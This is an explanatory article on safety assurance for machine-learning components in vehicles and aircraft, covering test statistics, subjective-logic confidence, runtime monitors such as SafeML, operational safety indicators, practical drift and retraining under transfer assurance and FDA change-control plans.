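In their calculation, Kläs and colleagues count only checks whose effect they can measure. They recommend general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs but leave them out, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

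The formula counts a miss as safe if the component has flagged it, which is correct only if the system then responds safely. If the car brakes sharply in fast traffic after each warning, the safety case has to account for that risk elsewhere.

### Carrying doubts about the evidence into the claim

Some doubts don't have a measured probability. The developers may suspect that a data set is unrepresentative without knowing by how much. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with such doubts. It describes the support for a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, they are:

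- belief b = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and colleagues' CUBICS method uses the same arithmetic for separate driving situations. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Because the uncertainty reflects only the size of the test, the researchers then increase it to allow for doubts about the quality of the data.

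Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe how to pass such doubts on to the claim. They point out that a test result depends on the data, and that the data in turn depend on how well the developers understand the task and its environment. A doubt at either level should weaken the conclusion. If w is the belief that the data are trustworthy, the rule is:

- new belief = w · b
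- new disbelief = w · d
- new uncertainty = 1 − w · (b + d)

If w is 0.9 for the cone detector, belief falls to 0.860, disbelief to 0.039, and uncertainty rises to 0.101. The expected recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty, so it falls from 95.6% to 91.1%. The result is as uncertain as one from a test with 18 cones, and testing more cones from the same data would hardly help. Herd and Burton found in their own experiments on traffic sign recognition that single scores tended to overestimate performance.

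The rule shows how a doubt affects the result, but someone still has to choose w, and for a strict target that choice decides the result. Even with perfect test scores, the expected miss rate is at least (1 − w) / 2, so the runway sign component can't meet its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ unless w is at least 0.9996. If w is 0.999, the expected miss rate is at least two and a half times the limit, and no expert can reliably distinguish a trust level of 0.999 from one of 0.9996. The result also depends on counting half the uncertainty as success, which is the usual default and not a measurement.

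*Safe AI* (2022) objects that engineers have no good reason to rely on such confidence figures without strong evidence that the figures are trustworthy. The objection is convincing if a developer uses a figure to show that a target has been met. It is weaker if the developer uses the figure to find the weakest part of the argument, since even a roughly correct estimate of w can show that better data would help more than another thousand images.

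Combining sources of evidence can also create false confidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) treats two opinions as independent only if their evidence doesn't overlap. If two teams test on the same recordings, adding their results together would count the same evidence twice.

### Errors that a larger test doesn't remove

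More test data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how often each condition occurs. If the runway component misses one sign in 10,000 in clear conditions and one in 500 in fog, it meets its target only if fog affects no more than about 5% of encounters. The safety case therefore depends on how often fog occurs as well as on the network's error rates.

Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect similar numbers of each kind of input for training, instead of matching the proportions found in service. Developers can correct for this with weights based on historical data or expert knowledge. Recording how often conditions occur also takes less work than testing, because nobody has to label the images. But a new kind of system may have no operating data.

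Wrong labels also limit what a test can prove. In the stop-sign example, wrong labels on 0.1% of the images reduce the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss, which is pessimistic, but they point out that the images people find hard to label tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. If 0.2% of the labels are wrong, the assumed misses alone reach the target rate, and no test result can support the claim. For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the same happens when one encounter in 5,000 has a wrong label.

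Simulators label their own data and can produce millions of encounters, but they don't reproduce every cause of error on the road or the runway. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary, provided that developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with some real tests. When the target is strict, those real tests may reveal very little about the simulator's accuracy. A component that misses one real sign in 1,000, five times the limit, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 real approaches without a miss, so engineers could believe that the real results agree with a simulator in which the component never fails.

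### Targets beyond the reach of testing

The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the target failure rate. The test for the runway component is large but feasible. For the stricter targets used for cars and aircraft, the test quickly becomes impossible.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter | 15,000 encounters |
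| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the EU's indicative figure for automated vehicles | 30 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the lane-keeping example | 300 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would take 10 years to reach 30 million hours and 100 years to reach 300 million. A single death in that time would increase the required hours by more than half. Developers who want to deploy such a system therefore have to support most of the claim with evidence other than a count of failures.

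### Asking less of the tests

One answer is to change the architecture so that no single component has to meet the whole target. Pai notes that the braking system has a single channel, in which any failure disables the alert, and that redundant or different channels would loosen the requirement on each. If two detectors failed independently, each could miss 1.4% of signs, because both would miss the same sign only 0.014 × 0.014, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴, of the time. Each detector would need about 210 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 1.4% limit.

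Almost all of that reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the two detectors fail independently. If one sign in 2,000 is so overgrown that both detectors miss it, the system exceeds its limit even if they detect every other sign. The engineers would again need 15,000 encounters to show by testing alone that such shared failures are rare enough.

So redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the engineers have another reason to expect the channels to fail independently. A second network trained on similar images gives them little reason to expect that. A database of sign positions combined with satellite navigation is a better candidate, because mud on the camera or a faded sign doesn't affect it. It can still fail in other ways, such as when its entries are outdated.

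Evidence from the design process can also help, but researchers disagree about how much it should count. Kläs and colleagues argue that careful construction removes faults but doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause a failure. They therefore leave this evidence out of the numerical argument and use it in a parallel argument that the developers have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Other researchers have used Bayesian methods to combine prior knowledge with test results for conventional software. In the simplest version, engineers might treat their design evidence as equivalent to 5,000 failure-free encounters and test only 10,000 more. Dong and colleagues say that such prior knowledge is hard to obtain for machine learning, and engineers cannot tell from a training record whether it should count as 5,000 encounters or 50.

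Design evidence is much stronger when it rules out a particular cause of failure. The rule that confirms a sign after six detections out of 12 is ordinary code with a clear specification. If the engineers prove that the code meets its specification, they don't need thousands of approaches to check the counting, but they still need them to measure how often the network detects a sign fewer than six times out of 12.

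Restricting how a system is used can reduce the testing needed the most. According to *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, how far developers can argue that a learned function is safe depends on the complexity of its task, environment, data and model. An aircraft that uses the braking system at only one airport might meet 40 signs. The engineers could test each sign repeatedly in different light and weather, and repair or replace any signs the network can't recognise. They would then have to generalise from their tests only to new conditions around familiar signs.

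However, the restriction has to hold in practice. If the engineers exclude fog, which affects 3% of encounters, and the system detects 99% of foggy encounters and switches off, it still operates in fog in 3 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters. If each of these counts as a failure, as Kläs and colleagues assume for untested conditions, they exceed the whole budget for missed signs. But if tests have shown that the component misses only one sign in 500 in fog, it misses a sign in these conditions in less than 10⁻⁶ of all encounters. Developers who narrow the permitted conditions should therefore keep testing just beyond them.

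## How does the system detect that it has left an acceptable state?

Restricting a system to clear weather reduces risk only if the system detects fog. The same is true of every degraded or fallback state in a safety case. The invented car's harm rate for detected degradation assumes that the car has slowed down, and the rate is a hundred times higher if the car doesn't detect the problem. The developers therefore have to show before deployment how often the car will detect the problem in time.

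That job falls to a runtime monitor, a mechanism that checks during operation whether the system can still rely on its ML component. Suppose the car drives into a bank of fog. The claim that it enters its degraded state safely has four parts:

- The monitor notices the fog, or the effect of the fog on the detector.
- It notices soon enough for the car to respond.
- The response works, so the car really does slow down.
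- Driving slowly is safe at that place, which it may not be on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

If the four parts of the claim hold in 99%, 95%, 99% and 98% of cases, with each percentage measured only over cases where the earlier parts held, the whole claim holds in about 91% of cases. Many published tests of monitors measure only the first part.

### Time to respond, and somewhere safe to go

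Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 31 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead and the detector misses her, the monitor has about two seconds to raise the alarm. A later alarm can make the collision less severe but can't prevent it.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* scores a monitor by its timeliness, the number of time steps between the alarm and the safety violation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for developers to set a threshold, a required response and a deadline for every monitored condition, and to name who confirms or resolves the event. The monitor's computing time counts against the deadline. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) warned that running a monitor on a vehicle's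 limited hardware can make the system miss its timing requirements.

A system can detect an unfamiliar input promptly and still respond in a way that leads to a bad outcome. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, does not brake when it detects an unfamiliar object, which is right if the object is a traffic cone but wrong if it is a construction worker.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a drone that has lost its position over a city. A neural network looks for landing zones without roads or buildings, and a monitor re-examines each candidate at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The researchers tested this on 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they assessed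 each zone separately, but only about a third when they assessed where the drone finally came down, because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with only the parachute.

### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Fog, light and rain, measured by separate sensors | Errors in permitted conditions, and conditions that no sensor measures |
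| The inputs | Unusual brightness in the camera image | Ordinary-looking images that the model gets wrong |
| The model's internal signals | Unusual values inside the network, or a low confidence score | Errors made with high confidence |
| The outputs | A pedestrian who disappears between two images | Consistent errors, such as a pedestrian the model never detects |

A monitor of the environment can use explicit rules. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. The car measures conditions such as fog, rain, light and its own speed. From these, a Bayesian network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and gives the variance of that estimate.

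Written rules have the advantage that people can check them, and two rules in the paper's own example contradict each other. The researchers used simulation results to refine the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). One of the resulting rules places the car outside the ODD above about 44 km/h. Another places it inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Both rules have the same limits on light and fog, so within those limits, both apply to a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain.

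Monitors of inputs and internal signals are usually meant to detect data unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of them measure something else. Some treat a model's uncertainty as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but a model can also be uncertain about a familiar sign that is half hidden. Others rely on unusual internal values, but an unfamiliar object can produce ordinary ones. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

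A model can read an unfamiliar sign correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag correct outputs and miss errors. The interviewed practitioners likewise found it unclear how a confidence score relates to correct behaviour, so they didn't know what condition to check.

Developers can combine monitors to cover more kinds of failure. In their safety argument templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. They treat the adequacy of the combined guards as its own claim and list reasons to doubt it.

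### SafeML, step by step

SafeML, the monitor from the platoon simulation, dates from 2020. In its original form, it watches a stream of inputs:

1. Before deployment, the developers store the distribution of each feature (brightness, for example) for each class in the training data. They store it as a curve that gives, for every value, the share of samples at or below it.
2. In operation, the system collects recent inputs in a buffer and groups them by the class the model assigns to them, because nobody has told it the true class.
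3. It draws the same curves for the buffer and measures how far they are from the stored ones. One such measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between two curves. If 50% of the training images but 90% of the buffered images are darker than a certain value, the distance is at least 0.4.
4. It compares the distance with a threshold. A later version adds a resampling test to check that the difference is not due to chance.
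5. Below the threshold, the system trusts the model. Slightly above it, the system can collect more data, and far above it, the system takes another action, such as calling a human operator.

The method did not specify how many inputs to collect (the buffer size) or how large a distance to tolerate (the threshold). In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose both. They set the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They started the threshold at the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the model misclassified, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and compared the rates of true and false alarms.

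This was tested in a driving simulator with models that classified driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. The power analysis gave a sample size of at most 91, which was increased to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was three to four times as large for misclassified samples as for correctly classified ones, so it carries information about errors.

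SafeML was less consistent as an alarm. The researchers found suitable thresholds for moderate drivers with three of the four distance measures they tried, but they call the ratio of true to false alarms for dangerous drivers "exceptionally worse". The test was also easy, because a buffer counted as correct if the model got 96 of its 120 samples right, and as incorrect only if the model got every sample wrong. The results therefore don't show how SafeML would respond if the model got half the samples in a buffer wrong.

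The network was 99.73% accurate on German traffic signs and made too few errors for a test, so the researchers left one class of sign out of its training. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the errors came from that class. With a suitable threshold, SafeML then separated correct and incorrect classifications completely. This is good evidence that SafeML can detect a kind of sign the network was not trained on, but weak evidence that it can catch ordinary errors on familiar kinds of sign.

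The four-second buffer also limits what SafeML can protect against. It may be fine for fog that lasts half an hour but not for a single pedestrian in a dark coat. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds, and the monitor in the pedestrian example had only two seconds. If mud hits the lens, three quarters of the buffered images are still clean one second later.

Researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and to the internal layers of a network. For their platoon, Arshadizadeh and colleagues replaced the long buffer with a test on the pixels of each image. The test flags an image if any of its three colour channels differs significantly from the training images (p-value of 0.01 or less). This removes the wait but may cause more false alarms, because one photograph nearly always has a narrower range of colours than thousands of photographs pooled. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat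 and Papadopoulos, 2025) still describes tuning the threshold as a challenge, even though methods for adjusting it automatically exist.

Whatever the threshold, the distance is a sign that the model may be wrong, not a measure of harm. Fresh snow on an empty road can produce a large distance while nobody is in danger. A pedestrian in a dark coat hardly changes the image's pixel distribution, even though the car may hit her. A developer therefore can't put a distance into the risk sum, or argue that half the distance means half the risk.

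### The price of a stricter threshold

Guerin and colleagues define three measures that take a monitor's consequences into account. In their simplest form, each is a share of all cases:

- Safety gain: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- Residual hazard: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- Availability cost: the model is right and the monitor rejects its output.

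Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so a stricter threshold can only move errors from residual hazard to safety gain. It usually also raises the availability cost.

The figures below are for 10,000 encounters between the invented car and a pedestrian. The detector fails in 100 of them, and the car stops whenever the monitor rejects an output. Suppose that one in ten undetected failures causes a serious injury, and that one in a thousand stops causes one because another vehicle hits the car from behind.

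| Threshold | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Stops | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Loose | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 150 | 5.2 |
| Medium | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.0900 | 980 | 3.0 |
| Strict | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.4000 | 4,095 | 4.6 |

Going from the loose to the medium threshold prevents about two injuries but makes the car stop six and a half times as often. The strict threshold cuts the residual hazard to a quarter, but injuries go up because the extra stops do more harm than the failures they prevent. The simple form of residual hazard doesn't reflect this increase in injuries because it counts every stop as safe. A monitor that rejects everything leaves no residual hazard, but *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) calls a monitor that offers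 absolute safety undesirable because of its performance.

In their general form, the three measures compare what happens to the whole system afterwards, with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues show how much this matters using a simulated car that brakes for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Their monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible.

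Image by image, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors and rejected correct outputs in only 6.5% of images. Over 53 simulated drives with various image faults, it prevented about four of eight accidents but reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%, partly because a single false alarm ended the drive. A low false-alarm rate per image is therefore weak evidence that the system is usable. The simulation let the car stop instantly, so a real car would probably have avoided fewer accidents.

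### Three monitors on a runway detector

Aircraft that land with the help of a camera need to find the runway in each image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put three monitors around a small neural network that does this:

- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach, which runs from 3 nautical miles out to 0.08, or about 150 metres.
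- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks values inside the network. During training, it draws boxes around the values that accompany correct detections, and in operation it rejects detections whose values fall outside them.

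Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images were inside the ODD. The researchers discarded the rest, trained the network on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that didn't match the true one closely enough. By this strict standard, the network was wrong in 20.2% of images.

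The last column below follows from the published figures. It gives the error rate among the images that the monitors let through.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
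| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting as many images at random would have caught 41%. An aircraft that acted only on accepted images would still get a wrong answer for 17.7% of them, hardly better than with no monitor. The OMS monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected. By itself, it caught almost twice as many as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

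The lack of evidence outside the ODD justifies the ODD monitor better than its safety gain does. The developers have no training images or test evidence for approaches outside the ODD, so the safety case can't rely on the network there even if it happens to work. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical systems. They also judge each image separately and don't simulate what the aircraft does after a rejection. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers the last 150 metres of the permitted approach in about two seconds, which leaves the crew little time to take over.

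### When the model and the monitor fail together

A detector's failure rate can be multiplied by its monitor's miss rate to give the rate of undetected failures only if the monitor is as likely to miss a real failure of the detector as any other failure. If so, a detector that fails in one encounter in 1,000, with a monitor that misses one failure in 100, should have an undetected failure in one encounter in 100,000.

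Suppose instead that half of the detector's failures happen in fog, which affects 1% of encounters, and that the monitor misses half of the failures in fog but only 0.5% elsewhere. Undetected failures then occur in about one encounter in 4,000, 25 times as often. A test that planted errors evenly across encounters would not reveal the problem, because the monitor would still miss only about 1% of the planted errors.

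Dario and colleagues showed this in their second experiment, in which they degraded the same test images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness, at three strengths each. The table gives some of the results, converted into the share of the network's errors that each monitor caught.

| Test images | Network wrong | Errors caught by the OMS monitor | Errors caught by the OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
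| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weak Gaussian noise | 32% | 12% | 100% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 60% | 6% | 100% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82% | 6% | 100% |
| Weak frosted blur | 27% | 18% | 19% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% |

The OMS monitor got worse as noise made the network worse. Under strong noise, it rejected 46% of the network's correct answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so when it raised an alarm, the network was probably right. One likely cause is that the monitor examines the values behind each detection. If noise hides the runway completely, the network may detect nothing, which leaves the monitor with nothing to examine.

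The OOD monitor doesn't use the network, and it rejected every image with strong noise. Dario and colleagues recommend placing it first for this reason and accept the lost availability because such noise is rare. But a separate monitor can still miss changes that harm the network. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the OOD monitor rejected 19% of images, the same as without blur. Together, the two monitors still accepted wrong answers on 27.5% of the blurred images, which is higher than the network's error rate on ordinary images with no monitor.

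On the ordinary images, the three monitors missed errors almost independently. Together they caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% they would have caught if their misses had been fully independent. A developer who tested only on ordinary images could therefore conclude that it was safe to assume independence, and then lose most of the OMS monitor's protection on noisy images.

A monitor with its own sensor avoids some shared causes of failure but can still lose power along with the detector. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes other ways a monitor can fail, including out-of-date information, an interrupted service and so many alerts that nobody responds to them. It recommends that developers specify how the system behaves when the monitor fails, and keep critical protection on board in case a remote service becomes unavailable.

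The safety case needs to show what share of the model's actual failures the monitor catches in time, measured separately for each condition that makes the model worse. Good models produce few failures to measure this on. Developers can create more by deliberately degrading images, but must then show that the artificial faults resemble real ones. If they can't, the cautious choice is to assume the monitor catches no failures in that condition, and either keep the system out of that condition or show that the risk is tolerable without the monitor.

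## What happens to the argument when the model or its surroundings change?

A safety case describes a system as its developers expect it to be when it goes into service. The argument relies on assumptions about the environment, the users and the model, and any of those assumptions can become false later.

A change in the environment can make a model's errors more frequent even if its accuracy stays the same. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues describe a component that classifies an object correctly 87% of the time. Its safety case assumes that the component encounters the object once every ten hours, and so makes an error about every 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, the component makes an error about every 38 hours.

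Users can change too. Suppose software misses 6% of tumours on scans, and radiologists who read every scan find 80% of the tumours it misses, so 1.2% of all tumours go unnoticed. After two years of mostly correct results, the radiologists trust the software more, read less carefully and find only half of the tumours it misses, so 3% go unnoticed.

Developers also replace the model, because they collect more data in operation and want to train on it. The retrained network is a different function from the one they tested.

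### Safety indicators

A safety indicator is a quantity that developers measure in operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives it three parts: a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which developers measure the metric. An example is "at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations".

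Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that a metric alone is not an indicator. A count of 40 hard-braking events across a fleet in a month means little until the developers say which claim it bears on and how many events would be too many. Developers who follow UL 4600 need such indicators. An indicator builds up over weeks or months and shows when to revise the system or its safety case, whereas a runtime monitor has seconds to protect one vehicle.

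An indicator that counts accidents gives little warning, because it responds only after harm has occurred and may need a million operations to show anything. Indicators for smaller claims can respond earlier. Laxman and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself through roadworks. Experts rate each of the lowest-level claims and state how much information they have, and the developers look more closely at any claim whose uncertainty exceeds 0.2. This leads to four indicators. One tracks how often the car first detects an object with too little time left before a collision, and two track how often the car's controller reaches its upper or lower limit. The researchers don't give numerical thresholds for these indicators. Their selection rule would also miss any claim that the experts confidently reject, because such a claim has no uncertainty.

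Many useful quantities are hard to measure in operation because nobody labels the images, so Picardi and colleagues suggest some substitutes. If a car's satellite navigation places it on a British motorway and its detector reports a 30 mph sign, the detection is probably false. On a farm drone with a six-channel camera, three channels that agree might predict another channel's result 98% of the time, so a drop in that rate suggests that something has changed. Developers can also count events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops.

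An indirect measurement can hide changes in both the component and its surroundings. Picardi and colleagues propose checking how often a component meets an object by counting the component's own detections. If the object becomes twice as common while the component starts to miss half of the cases it would previously have detected, the count stays the same.

There is little evidence on how well such measurements work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a method or tool for monitoring machine learning, for safety and other purposes. Only nine evaluated their method or tool in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

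### Revising the risk of a taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai show how a measurement taken during operation can change a risk estimate. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. Several barriers are meant to keep the aircraft from running off the side of the runway, including one that disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted and another that applies the emergency brakes.

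The calculation covers one set of conditions: 25 knots, a wet runway, dusk and low visibility.

1. Before deployment, the disengagement barrier works in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 24/32 = 0.75.
2. The developers set an indicator for it: at most two failures in ten taxi operations.
3. In service, the operators want to free the runway sooner, so they let the aircraft stray further before the network disengages. The indicator keeps the original definition of a failure, and by that definition the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations.
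4. The developers add the new results to the old ones. The estimate falls to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714.
5. They also revise how often the centreline markings are hidden, from 10 in 200 operations to 14 in 210, or from 5% to 6.7%.
6. With both changes, the probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the new figure by the old gives a risk ratio of 1.49.

The aircraft stays in the same "low" risk category because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. An organisation that watched only the category would not notice that the risk had risen by half.

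Step 3 is important because if the operators had also relaxed the definition of a failure, late disengagements would have counted as successes and the indicator would have stayed green.

The numbers are only illustrative, and some are poorly chosen. A barrier with a reliability of exactly 0.75 would fail more than twice in ten operations 47% of the time, so this indicator would often flag a barrier that works just as the safety case assumes. Even four or more failures would happen 22% of the time by chance.

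Steps 4 and 5 count the same ten operations differently. Step 5 assumes that the markings were hidden in four of them and that the barrier failed each time. Step 4 counts the other six as successes for the barrier, although it wasn't needed in them. If the developers count only the four operations in which the barrier was needed, its reliability falls to 24/36 = 0.67 and the risk ratio rises to roughly 1.7.

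Another difficulty is that the operators have altered the barrier since the 32 tests. The more tests the developers ran before deployment, the less a change in the barrier's performance in service moves the estimate. With 3,200 tests and the same success rate, four failures in ten uses would lower the estimate only from 0.750 to 0.7495. Developers who know that a barrier has changed should therefore give the old results less weight or start again.

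### Practical drift

The late disengagement is an example of what safety researchers call practical drift, in which the way people operate a system gradually moves away from what its safety case describes. Each step trades some safety margin for better performance and seems reasonable. Because nothing bad happens, nobody sees the step as a violation. It becomes normal practice, and the next step starts from there. Denney and Pai compare drift to motorists all driving slightly above the speed limit.

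In the example, the operators begin to tolerate larger deviations from the centreline, so the emergency brakes come on later. The probability of leaving the runway rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per operation, 15 times the approved baseline. The airport would see shorter waits, and it would still have a 79% chance of completing a thousand such operations without an excursion.

Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time, since a steady rise would reveal practical drift before an accident does. They distinguish this drift from changes outside the system, such as worse weather, which show up as changes in how often initiating events occur.

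This works only if the indicators cover the parts of the argument that people are likely to relax. Denney and Pai therefore want the indicators and the safety case to be consistent, meaning that each indicator belongs to a claim that explains why the number matters, and each quantity in the argument has an indicator. For example, one assumption in the argument is that markings are hidden in 5% of operations, so somebody has to count how often this happens.

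Two mappings define consistency between a safety argument and its indicators. F extracts the indicators from an argument, and G builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. Applying G and then F must return the same indicators. Applying F and then G must return an argument that the original refines, so the original may contain extra reasoning. Consistency is about structure, so a safety case can be consistent while half its indicators are over their limits. The definition doesn't yet cover changes to the barriers themselves, such as replacing one with another.

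### Why a better average is not enough

Retraining can invalidate a safety case even if the new model scores higher. Here are invented results for a pedestrian detector before and after its developers retrain it on 100,000 new images from city centres.

| | Encounters | Missed by the old model | Missed by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road workers | 200 | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Other pedestrians | 9,800 | 490 (5%) | 294 (3%) |
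| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 334 (3.3%) |

Overall recall rises from 95% to 96.7%, but the car now misses four times as many road workers. Training a network on new data can make it lose an ability it had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually mix old data with new to prevent this. Picardi and colleagues warn that even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects on the model.

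Retraining can also undermine other parts of the argument. The retrained network may miss fewer images but miss them in longer runs, which defeats a rule that combines several images. Its confidence scores may be higher or lower overall, so the old threshold no longer balances misses against false alarms. A monitor that compares the network's internal values with stored ones will still be using values from the old network.

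Changing the model also restarts the count of failure-free operation. For the runway sign detector, developers can replay 15,000 recorded approaches through the new network, as long as they didn't use those recordings to train it. They can't do the same with a car's driving record, because the new model would have driven differently. If a fleet needs ten years of driving without a death to support its safety target, and the company updates the driving model every three months, it replaces each version after a fortieth of the driving required.

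### Carrying an argument over to a new model

Under current practice, developers who retrain a model would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process. Picardi and colleagues, from the University of York, want the work to be proportionate to the change. They call their proposal transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in which developers keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest.

While writing the original safety case, the developers go through its assumptions, context and evidence and set up a monitor for each condition that would undermine the argument if it changed. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, one monitor would detect children's voices. When a monitor detects a change, or the developers want to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected, a step Picardi and colleagues don't expect to automate. The developers may then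 restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. If they do retrain it, they choose a method that keeps as much of the argument valid as possible, then redo the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

Picardi and colleagues think developers may not need to repeat the work on old data or on frozen layers. This is more convincing for the data, because the labels on an old image are as accurate as they were before. A frozen layer also computes the same values as before, but the retrained layers after it may process those values differently. The model's output for any image can therefore change, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

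The table applies this reasoning to a model that developers retrain with extra data for the same task.

| Part of the safety case | Can developers keep it? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and system safety requirements | Yes, if the use and the environment are the same |
| Model requirements | Yes, if the processing after the model is the same and still suits the new pattern of errors |
| Labels and collection records for old data | Yes, but they have to check the balance of the combined data |
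| Labels and collection records for new data | No |
| Training log and internal test results | No |
| Verification results | No; they can reuse the images only if nobody trained or selected the new model on them |
| Proof that conventional code is correct | Yes, if the code is the same |
| Monitor thresholds and tests of the monitor | No, if they depend on the model or its training data |
| Tests of the complete system | No, at least wherever the model affects the outcome |

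Most of the work saved is in the top rows of the table, while evidence on how often the model fails must be gathered again after each change. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model. They also have no guidance on when to gather more data, relabel existing data or restrict the system.

### Approving changes in advance

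Requiring a full review of every retrained model would discourage manufacturers from improving their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Once FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

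A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports. For software that looks for cancer in X-ray images, they might look like this:

- Planned changes: retrain the network on scans from more hospitals and newer scanners, for the same kinds of patient and the same purpose.
- Method for developing, validating and introducing them: test each version on scans kept away from the developers, and release it only if it finds at least 93% of all cancers and 85% of each listed rare type.
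- Assessment of their impact: explain what could get worse, such as false alarms on older scanners, and how the tests would reveal it.

Using the software on children would fall outside this plan.

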